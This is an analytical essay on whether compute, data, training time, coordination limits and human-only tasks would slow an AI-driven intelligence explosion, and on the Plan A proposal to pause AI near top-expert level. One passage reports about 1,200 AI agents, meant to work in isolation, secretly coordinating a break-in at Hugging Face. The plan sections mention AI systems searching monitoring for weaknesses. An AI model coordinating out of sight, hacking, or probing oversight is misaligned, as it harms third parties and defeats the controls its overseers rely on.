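Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The total comes from documents OpenAI showed investors, which include projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI also guessed that OpenAI was spreading its research compute costs over two years. If OpenAI was spreading them over three, the share for final runs falls to about 8 percent.

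Two much smaller Chinese companies had to disclose their spending before they sold shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared that spending with the estimated cost of the models each company released:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
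| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so their share of the computation is smaller.

Newer figures are less detailed. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at a projected $9 billion for 2025, although GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use. Anthropic does not say how much of that was for experiments.

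Companies clearly think experiments are worth a lot of money, but their spending on them does not show how much progress would be held back if compute stopped growing while the research workforce grew a hundredfold.

### How far labour can replace compute

Whether a shortage of computing power would hold progress back depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When the price of one input rises by 1 percent relative to another, a cost-minimising company cuts its use of that input relative to the other by σ percent. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When they are complements, a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve.

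The usual formula for research effort F, with compute K and labour L equally important, is

F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, effort is the square root of K × L. Suppose K stays at 1 and labour rises from 1 to 100. With σ = 2, effort rises to (½ + ½ × 10)², or about 30. With σ = 1, it rises to 10. With σ = 0.1, the labour term almost vanishes and effort rises by only 8 percent. The table adds two values of σ in between and shows effort with unlimited labour.

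| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30× | No limit |
| 1 | 10× | No limit |
| 0.83 | 6× | 32× |
| 0.71 | 4× | 6× |
| 0.1 | 1.08× | 1.08× |

The limits also depend on the weight given to each input. If compute has a weight of two-thirds instead of a half, the limit for σ = 0.71 falls from about 6 to 3.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when acceleration would sustain itself if AI can replace human researchers but compute is fixed. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, and the returns to research effort, r, must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the two inputs are equally important, r must exceed 2, because labour contributes only half of the effort. If σ is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as research goes on. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible,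 since a fixed staff of human researchers could then produce an intelligence explosion too.

Even the middle case, where σ is 1, is hard to satisfy. Ho and Whitfill used rough figures for a leading laboratory where algorithmic efficiency tripled each year while compute grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, these figures give an r of about 0.95 when both inputs grow. With compute fixed, only labour's one-third weight counts, so the effective value of r is about 0.3.

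AI systems that do research also need chips, so a company with a fixed stock of chips has to choose between running more of these systems and running more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues treat a shortage of inference compute as a separate possible bottleneck.

### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ at four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. They had data on DeepMind for all eleven years, on OpenAI from 2016, and on Anthropic and DeepSeek for a few recent years, which gave 27 yearly observations.

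Their method estimates σ from how companies respond to changes in prices. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond by using ten times as much compute per employee, σ is 1. If they use a hundred times as much, σ is 2, and if they don't change the mix at all, σ is 0. Whitfill and Wu took wages from financial statements where they could and otherwise estimated them from job advertisements and salary websites. They priced compute at what it cost to rent the chips each company was probably using.

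In the baseline version, research depends on labour and total research compute. This gave σ = 2.58, so labour and compute would be very good substitutes.

In the other version, research depends on labour and the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. These experiments take more compute as the models grow. This version gives an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in this model of research, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, a value of zero means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments of this size.

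The results differ because the price of compute fell while training runs grew. As compute got cheaper relative to wages, companies used far more of it per employee, which makes compute and workers look like good substitutes. But the largest runs grew so fast that a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. A company that spends a larger share on something as its price rises probably has no good replacement for it.

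The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company and every year, which assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments stayed constant, even though the second version is meant to measure how companies respond when that number changes. An error in the ratio would do no harm if it were the same every year, but they acknowledge that the near-zero estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a lot.

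Whitfill and Wu see an argument for each version. The baseline has better data, but if it were right, accounting for training compute should not have changed the estimate of σ, which instead fell from 2.58 to about zero. The fixed ratio also weakens this test, because it makes research compute proportional to training compute. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, which could lower the estimate even if the baseline were right.

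The near-zero result stayed near or below zero in all their checks. The baseline was less stable, falling to 1.49 when they used only the years since 2020 and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They call the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold from the baseline.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They think the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to.

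### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson had already argued against the compute objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), answering critics who took their estimates of σ from other industries. In US manufacturing, for example, one estimate of σ between labour and capital is about 0.7, which would limit the speed-up in AI research to about sixfold. The estimates he had heard of implied limits from twofold to a hundredfold.

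Davidson gives good reasons not to rely on these figures. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around an input that has become plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

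He thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, partly because, after talking to AI researchers, he judges that unlimited superintelligent labour would surely speed up software progress more than tenfold. That judgement is plausible, but it comes close to assuming the answer. His arguments about how research could get by with less compute are stronger.

Researchers might get around a shortage of compute by testing ideas on models that use an ever smaller share of a company's compute and extrapolating from the results. Davidson notes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world can therefore run fewer frontier-sized experiments than it could ten years ago, but algorithmic progress has not slowed.

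This evidence is useful because it comes from AI research itself. But some of the measured progress came from algorithms that help only in large training runs, so growth in those runs may have hidden a slowdown in new ideas. In a guest essay for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson also reports that his team at the University of Chicago found that the improvements that help most at scale need the most compute to find and confirm, which suggests that a shortage of compute would slow progress.

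Better extrapolation from small runs may also give only a one-time gain. If researchers learn to draw reliable conclusions from runs a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many experiments with the same computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed improvement like this does not affect whether an intelligence explosion happens. For the number of experiments to keep up with a growing AI workforce, researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller runs.

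Davidson's most important reply is that experiments need less computing power as software improves. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability and double its AI workforce. Both inputs to research then grow together, so the condition for acceleration is again that r is above 1, whatever the value of σ.

But better algorithms also improve the largest models. Suppose a company has enough research compute for ten full-sized training runs a year, and its algorithms become twice as efficient. It can now run 20 experiments a year on models as capable as its old flagship. But the same algorithms will make its next flagship more capable on the same chips, and an experiment at that new level will take as much compute as a full-sized run did before, so the company can still run only ten of those a year. Davidson is therefore right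 if researchers can learn what they need from models at a fixed level of capability, but not if they have to experiment on models as capable as the newest flagship.

A cap on training runs would favour his side of this argument, because it would fix the physical size of the largest run while a company's total compute could keep growing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that pace, a company with enough compute for ten full-sized experiments a year would have enough for 160 a year after two years. Experiments would be scarce only if something also limited the supply of chips.

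AI systems doing research might also waste less computing power by designing experiments more carefully, stopping failing ones early and not testing bad ideas. Davidson cites a survey in which eight human AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. The median answer was six times. These are guesses about human talent, but there does seem to be a lot of waste to remove. Only about 20 of the 700 changes that Andrej Karpathy's agent tried helped, so perfect foresight would have saved about 97 percent of its trials.

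That saving also has a limit, because even a perfect judge of ideas would have to run the 20 useful experiments to confirm and combine them. A 35-fold saving would make up for a large shortage of compute, but after that the number of experiments would limit progress again. Some AI systems already predict the success of some ideas better than experts do, but they are still far from perfect.

Finally, Davidson argues that AI can improve in several ways, and that progress can continue if just one of them avoids the bottleneck. Better scaffolds need no large training run, and models can produce data for their own further training. Ho agrees that the shortage may matter less for progress from better data, such as new tasks for reinforcement learning. But these methods also use compute. A model may need many attempts at each new task to learn anything, and someone has to check that the task improves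 a large model. Such gains seem more likely to produce drift than a long acceleration.

Davidson concludes that compute would probably not limit an acceleration in its early stages. He thinks it makes little difference whether σ is 0.83 or 1 until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But by his own formula, a thousandfold increase in labour would already speed up research about 32 times if σ is 1, and only 10 times if it is 0.83.

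He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Ho, who expects strong compute bottlenecks, puts the chance of a similar amount of software progress in a year at about 15 percent. Their forecasts are therefore closer than a reader would expect from their arguments.

Ending a plateau at human level would also take far less than a 100,000-fold gain. Even if σ were as low as in manufacturing, an abundant AI workforce could make research up to six times as fast. A tenfold gain that would otherwise take two and a half years might then take five months, if new ideas did not get harder to find. A shortage of compute would keep AI researchers from speeding up research much only if σ were close to zero, in which case progress would depend mainly on how fast compute grew.

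### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked through that case. Their model starts from the same growth law as the models of an intelligence explosion, but the only input to research is experiment compute, E. The length of the tasks that AI can complete then depends on effective compute. In the long run,

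growth of task length = s × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E)

Here C is training compute, λ/β is r, and s is the percentage increase in task length from 1 percent more training compute, which they estimate at about 0.45. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate also halves the growth of task length.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in size but use much the same algorithms. Within each family, task length rose with training compute at a roughly constant rate on logarithmic scales, although it levelled off a little for the largest models. They regard this as consistent with their theory but not decisive. The result supports the link between compute and task length but does not show whether labour matters in research.

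The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which imply that growth slows from about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80 percent reliability seven years later than the earlier trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the levelling-off in the largest models is real, the delays would be even longer.

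The dates are already doubtful, because they are based on the older trend of task length doubling every seven months, and it has recently grown much faster. There was also no sign of a slowdown in 2026, when OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

The model also isn't evidence against a software intelligence explosion, because it assumes there won't be one, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. When they added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of task length by about 45 percent instead of 50. But they assumed the number of researchers would grow 1.6-fold a year, whereas an AI workforce could grow a hundredfold in a few months.

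Their formula can be used to estimate roughly how a cap on training runs would affect progress if AI labour made no difference. If training compute (C) stopped growing while experiment compute (E) grew as before, and λ/β is about 0.95, capability would grow at 0.95/1.95 of its original rate, or slightly less than half. If experiment compute stopped growing too, the growth rate would fall towards zero, but capability would still rise slowly, even in a model that gives compute as large a role as possible.

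### An experiment that could settle it

AI companies could measure σ directly by randomly assigning different resources to research teams. Ho and Whitfill propose randomised compute budgets, and Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials. For example, a company could give some teams ten times as much AI labour, some ten times as much compute, and some ten times as much of both, while leaving the rest unchanged.

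If both inputs rise tenfold, the formula predicts ten times the research effort whatever the value of σ. If only labour rises tenfold, it predicts 4.3 times the effort when σ is 2, 3.2 times when σ is 1, and 1.08 times when σ is 0.1. A modest trial could detect these differences if the company has a good measure of research output. Random assignment would also remove the main weakness of the historical data, which is that wages, chip prices and the size of training runs all changed together.

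The trial would also have to vary the size of the experiments, because the two versions of Whitfill and Wu's model differ mainly in how they treat size. Researchers could test the same ideas on models of several sizes to find the smallest size at which tests still identify the ideas that work best on the largest model. If that minimum size grows in proportion to the largest models, smaller experiments will not relieve the shortage.

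Teams in the same company share ideas, which could hide some of the difference between the groups. A trial of a few weeks could also make compute look like a tighter limit than it would be a year later, because teams with extra AI labour would still be learning how to use it.

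## Limits from data, time and work that AI cannot do

A company can buy more chips when it is short of computing power, but chips can't supply text that nobody has written. A training run also takes time, no matter how many AI researchers are waiting for the results, and research has to wait for people whenever it reaches a task that only they can do.

### The supply of text

Language models learned much of what they know from internet text, and larger training runs need more of it. The usual rule is to increase model size and training data in equal proportion, so a run with a hundred times the compute uses about ten times as much text. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, developers need roughly twice as much text every year. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress.

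One reply is that better algorithms learn more from the same text. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, who argued that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting". Doubling what an algorithm learns from each page has the same effect as doubling the amount of text. But that study covered pretraining up to 2023. If Beren Millidge is right that better data explains most of the progress, a shortage of good data would slow gains in algorithmic efficiency too.

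The text shortage matters less under a cap on training runs. If runs stop growing, so does the amount of text each one can use, and the text developers already have may be enough. Because the cap and the shortage both limit the growth of training runs, estimates of how long a ceiling would last should not count them as separate limits.

Ord notes that training data leaves out a lot that people cannot easily put into words or that depends on context. A very intelligent system could therefore still have no way to learn certain skills, and a cap on AI would not help with this.

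### Why biology may lag behind mathematics

Training models on their own attempts works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can quickly check the answers. Chan and colleagues expect that advances in biology may have to rely more on real-world feedback, which is slower, noisier or more expensive.

The DeepSeek model that learned to reason by trial and error made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps, with each step building on the one before. If each step took a week because cells had to grow in a laboratory, the same training would take 200 years. A company could finish in about two years by fitting the attempts into 100 weekly rounds, but each round would need 53,000 experiments, and the model would have only 100 chances to learn from its results. Noisy results would require even more experiments, because halving the random error in a result takes four times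 as many repeats.

Models can also learn biology from published research and old measurements, and apply reasoning skills from other fields. Nobody knows how far this would take them, and someone would still have to test any idea that goes beyond existing knowledge. AI could therefore stay near the level of human biologists for years after it passed human mathematicians.

Progress in AI software could meanwhile speed up, since slow feedback in biology would do little to slow AI research itself.

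### Why some steps have to wait for others

A training run adjusts a model over and over, and each adjustment starts from the result of the last. Chan and colleagues report that runs can now take three months or more. Until a run ends, researchers cannot use the new model to help build its successor.

Ord calls the time for one round of improvement the generation time. His main result is that capability can reach infinity at a definite date only if both of these conditions hold:

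- The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many rounds.
- The gains from the rounds add up without limit.

He illustrates this with a 1985 example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI takes over the work of making chips faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if the times shrank more slowly, to one year, eight months, six months and so on, their total would grow without limit, and capability would never reach infinity, however large the gain from each round.

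Ord thinks each round of improvement is likely to take some minimum time, which would rule out infinite growth. But AI could pass human level without growth coming close to infinite.

A worked example shows how much a fixed delay would help. Take the case from Chan and colleagues in which AI does all the research, r is about 1.4 and software quality first doubles in 4.5 months. Suppose also that improvements speed up research only when they reach a new model, which happens every three months. Research then goes at a fixed pace within each generation. If software quality is A at the start of a generation, at the end it is

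A + 0.405 × A^1.39

The 0.405 is three months of progress at the starting pace. For six-month generations it becomes 0.81. Starting from A = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Months since full automation | No delay | New model every 3 months | New model every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6× | 2.1× | 1.8× |
| 12 | 13× | 5.2× | 3.7× |
| 18 | About 1,900× | 18× | 8.6× |
| 24 | Infinite on paper | About 110× | 25× |

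The delay makes an enormous difference after 18 months but a modest one early on. A tenfold gain takes about 11 months with no delay, 15 with three-month generations and 18 or 19 with six-month ones. The delay matters even less if research gets harder quickly. With r at 0.7 (λ = 0.7 and β = 1), three-month generations add only about two months to the time a tenfold gain takes, because each new model does less to speed up research.

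Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could also shorten the wait by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, or by using more efficient training to reach a given capability sooner. They have no direct evidence on how much slow processes would delay progress, and it is unclear how much these workarounds can help. Ord expects the quickest kinds of improvement to run out first. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold might improve somewhat, but he doubts it would improve much unless the model inside it also changed.

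A cap on training compute might even shorten the wait. If a run may use only a fixed number of operations, a company that doubles its chips could finish it in about half the time, until the steps within the run cannot go any faster. Starting a new run every month would produce models more often, but it would help less because each model would still contain only ideas that researchers had before its run began.

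Ord also warns that progress could be dangerously fast even if it didn't accelerate. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed the same, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade.

### How many researchers can work at once

Adding researchers may stop helping even before a training run begins. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) argues that a second factory can double the output of robots, but a second research team that has the same idea as the first adds almost nothing.

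The standard growth law allows for some duplication, but it still assumes that each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, without end. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. He therefore proposes a different rule:

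useful research effort = the smaller of the effort available and the effort that can work in parallel

If a company's tools let at most 10,000 AI researchers usefully divide up a problem, a million would achieve no more than 10,000 would. Trammell calls whatever raises this limit "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's work on teams of agents as an example.

His main result is that automated research can then turn out in three ways:

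| How fast the limit rises | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the AI workforce | Progress accelerates as in the standard models |
| More slowly than the workforce, but faster than AI technology in general | Progress still explodes, but later |
| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Growth may become faster but does not keep accelerating |

An r below 1 still rules out an explosion in this model, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict one.

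Trammell says that researchers have barely studied how fast this limit rises. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records of experiments. He expects this to bring a large one-time jump. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, used a makeshift message board to organise a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This suggests that large groups of agents can already coordinate. But hacking is not research, and agents that work well together can still keep producing the same ideas.

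Copies of one model tend to share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to train more varied systems. Individual systems could also get better at choosing research directions, which would speed up progress without a larger workforce.

Trammell proposes measuring this limit by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time, such as making a small language model train faster. The point where extra agents mostly repeat each other's work would show how many can usefully take part. No one can say how much time this limit would add until someone runs such a test. The limit seems more likely to slow the later stages of an explosion than the first tenfold gain, when the AI workforce is still relatively small.

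### When the slowest task sets the pace

Even a well-coordinated AI workforce has to stop when a project reaches work that only people can do. Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much this matters. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor S, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies this to science. If AI does 40 percent of the work 90 times as fast, the whole project goes only about 65 percent faster.

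More powerful AI speeds up a project less and less if AI's share of the work stays the same. For example, if AI does 90 percent of a project and does that part 10 times as fast, the whole project goes 5.3 times as fast. If AI does its part 100 times as fast, the project goes 9.2 times as fast, and at 1,000 times, it goes 9.9 times as fast. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calls the benefit of extra capability the "marginal returns to intelligence". In this example, those returns have almost disappeared by the step from 100 to 1,000.

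The limit on research speed rises as AI takes over more of the work. If people still do 10 percent of it, research can go at most 10 times as fast as before, and if they do 1 percent, at most 100 times as fast. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly the human share shrinks, as in Tadepalli's model.

Under the growth law, when r is 1, research effort has to double each time software quality doubles to keep growth at the same rate. If the human staff stays the same size and AI does its own part almost instantly, the human share of the work has to halve each time, for example from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5. Growth accelerates if the share shrinks faster than that, even though people remain necessary throughout, and slows if the share shrinks more slowly.

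*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors. Research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive when these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The paper finds that bottlenecks do not change this result if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

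In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors sends growth to infinity within six years. Because the simulation is simple, it is better evidence that a little automation outside software can matter than that the process would take six years. Chan and colleagues add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

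Help from other sectors may also come slowly. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* roughly estimates the chance that each feedback loop could sustain an acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. But the two more likely loops are also slower, because better software can be used almost immediately, while Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements usually need years of manufacturing and construction.

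A ceiling on AI capability could keep people doing some of this work for longer. People often do a research task because AI is not yet good enough at it, and a ceiling slows the improvement that would let AI take over. This effect weakens as AI capability gradually rises.

### Which limit could add the most time

The table below gives rough estimates of how much each limit would delay a tenfold gain in software quality. That gain equals about a year of recent progress at the frontier. If AI did all the research and nothing else slowed progress, it would take about 11 months in the fast case above.

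| Rank | Limit | Time added to a tenfold gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work that only people can do | From almost nothing to about 4½ years | Calculation for the upper end |
| 2 | Waiting three to six months for each new model | About 2 to 7 months | Calculation with assumed growth rates |
| 3 | Shortage of data | Little under a cap on training runs, but perhaps years in fields such as biology | Guess |

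The upper estimate of the delay from human work assumes that AI's contribution to research stops growing now, which is unlikely because AI's share of the work has been rising quickly. Under that assumption, total research effort would stay the same, and a tenfold gain from the starting pace in the worked example would take about 67 months instead of 11. The earlier figure of 41 months for a fixed human staff assumes a faster start, with the first doubling taking only 4.5 months. If AI could already do nearly everything that expert researchers do, human work might add only a few weeks of delay and waiting for new models would matter more, so ranking human work first is a guess.

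Putting data last is also a guess, though there is some reason for it, because a text shortage and a cap on training runs overlap. In biology, slow feedback would probably come first.

The delays can overlap, so the total may be less than their sum. For example, if people review the last round of experiments while the next model trains, the review may add no time.

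## What a deliberate ceiling has to restrict, and the pressure that builds under it

None of the natural limits is likely to stop AI at expert level, so a plateau there would probably require a rule. That rule could leave open any of the four routes to stronger AI: better algorithms, better use of finished models, training on a model's own attempts, and AI-run research.

### Four kinds of ceiling

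Governments could limit the largest training run, the compute that companies use for research, the research itself, or the capability of the finished systems.

| What the ceiling limits | Better algorithms | Better use of finished models | Training on own attempts | AI-run research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | Open | Open | Mostly open | Open |
| All research compute | Slowed | Open | Slowed | Slowed |
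| Capability research | Closed if regulators recognise it | Partly open | Closed if regulators recognise it | Closed if regulators recognise it |
| Measured capability | Closed if tests detect the gain | Open after the test | Closed if tests detect the gain | Closed if tests detect the gain |

A cap on the largest training run is the simplest to define, but it restricts the least. Its effect on training from a model's own attempts depends on whether it counts the compute used to generate those attempts, which was nearly all of the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* examined whether developers could get around such a cap by running finished models for longer, and concluded that this would not make the cap completely ineffective. MIRI itself proposes caps of this kind, so it has a stake in the answer.

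A limit on research compute restricts how many experiments and AI researchers a company can run. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, suggests requiring companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and letting them use 20 percent for research. Research compute could still grow under this rule because the limit is a share of the total. If a company's total compute quadruples in a year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, its research compute can quadruple too. Regulators would also have to tell research from customer service when the same models do both.

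To enforce a ban on capability research, someone has to recognise that research. One reader of the AI Futures Project's plan imagined an Indian company publishing a paper about training data that makes its AI more pleasant to use. The regulator approves the data, and academics then notice that the model also seems smarter, although standard tests don't show it. The scenario is quite realistic, since Tülu 3 got better at mathematics by accident in much the same way.

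A limit on measured capability in principle covers gains from any source, but it is only as reliable as the tests. A regulator who used the wrong harness might have approved GPT-6 Astra by mistake. Users can also find better ways to run a model after it has passed.

### What Plan A would restrict

The most detailed proposal for a pause near human level, Plan A, combines several of these limits. *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, presents Plan A as a year-by-year scenario that it recommends rather than forecasts. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

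The author of Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), who wrote small parts of the scenario, describes the main steps:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down about 98.5 percent of existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect.
2. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate.
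3. In the mid-2030s, the ceiling stops rising when AI is about as capable as the best human experts.
4. AI systems at that level spend the following years on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend.

Kokotajlo calls Plan A's stopping point "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at the very top of the human range. The plan limits what each system can do much more tightly than how many systems there are. He expects the AI population to double once or twice a year and to think far faster than people do. Plan A therefore accepts what Ord calls a labour explosion and relies on rules to keep most of that labour away from capability research.

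The plan requires companies to publish how they train their models, and an international consortium decides which algorithms are too dangerous to use. It aims for most improvement to come from larger training runs. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think publication would also weaken the incentive to look for better algorithms, because no company could keep a discovery to itself. One critic replied that Google published the transformer freely, so AI researchers don't need secrecy to make discoveries. That is a fair point, but leading companies now spend billions on research they mostly keep private, and some of that spending would probably stop under the plan.

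### Why its authors think the pause could last

The main argument that the pause would last is that a cheat could hide only a little compute. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* gives a best guess that an intelligence explosion with a tenth of the compute would go 6 times as slowly, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. By that rule of thumb, if an explosion would take a year with all the world's compute, a hidden project with 1.5 percent of it would need about 26 years, or between 10 and 44 across the interval. But no single company would have all the world's compute in an open race. If the leader had a fifth of it, the hidden project would have about a thirteenth as much as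 the leader and would need seven or eight years to do what the leader could do in one. The hidden project could also use the algorithms that everyone else had to publish.

The plan does not assume that the pause will hold indefinitely. Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons to finish within a decade or two: the hidden project might succeed, chips and algorithms might improve until a university could train a dangerous system, and the agreement itself might collapse. The START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the plan puts the chance of its agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent, or about 6 percent a year if the risk is constant.

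A critique called *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan explains how governments would see what companies are doing but contains no procedure for making decisions. That is a serious gap in a plan with a moving ceiling, because the two countries could disagree over each increase.

### How a pause stores up fuel

While a limit holds AI capability down, companies can keep buying chips and earning money, and researchers can keep having ideas that no one is allowed to use. These unused resources build up into an overhang, which could make progress much faster once the limit fails.

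Tom Davidson makes this criticism in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills up with wooden buildings. Under the plan, software progress pauses in about 2030, but the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and about another 100-fold by 2040. He uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about 5 times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

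These figures are sensitive to the estimate, so the next table repeats the calculation with the AI Futures Project's best guess of 6 and the two ends of its interval. It assumes that extra compute speeds up an explosion as much as a shortage slows it down.

| Speed-up from ten times the compute | Length of the explosion in 2033 | Length in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5× | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5× (Davidson) | 15 days | 14 hours |
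| 6× | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8× | 6 days | 2 hours |

The last column is not believable. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take a fixed time, however much compute there is. But Davidson's argument still works if an explosion takes longer than a day, as long as it finishes before other countries can respond. A month might be short enough.

A country that broke the agreement could also immediately use every published algorithm that the consortium had banned. The economy in Plan A roughly doubles every year, so there would be far more money to spend. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to start an intelligence explosion.

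Davidson also points out that if a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, a pause long enough for the world's compute to grow 10,000-fold could make one possible. Someone who already thinks disaster is nearly certain would see little added risk in this, but someone who puts the risk at 10 percent could see a large increase.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project knew about the problem before it published the plan, and Davidson had raised it in comments on a draft. The plan addresses it by making the new compute easy to destroy. In the scenario, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. Chips stop working unless the other side keeps sending encrypted permission. If either country breaks the agreement, the other destroys the violator's data centres. Kokotajlo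 says the aim is to return roughly to the situation before the deal.

Davidson doubts this would work. Detecting a breach could take days, especially if the cheating country had millions of expert-level AI systems looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. That country could also copy its best models elsewhere before the attack.

His main worry is whether the other country would go through with it. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation, but the same fear would work against Plan A. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres, China could expect to lose its own and would end up further behind. In the scenario, China holds 20 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States 35 percent, but the compute that would survive in storage is split 8 to 80 in America's favour. To prevent a quick recovery, each side would also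 have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy.

This is a strong objection. The threat becomes less credible as the stock of compute grows, which is also when the plan relies most on the threat.

Davidson would prefer to start by banning new chip factories and data centres instead, letting capability rise slowly through better software. That would leave less hardware available for a sudden jump in capability, and governments could switch to expanding hardware later if software progress turned out to be too dangerous. Switching in the other direction would mean destroying valuable data centres. But algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and efficient new designs might reason in ways people can't read. He is not sure which approach is safer. The AI Futures Project also suggests working out a version that limits compute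 instead of algorithms, partly because it would be easier to enforce.

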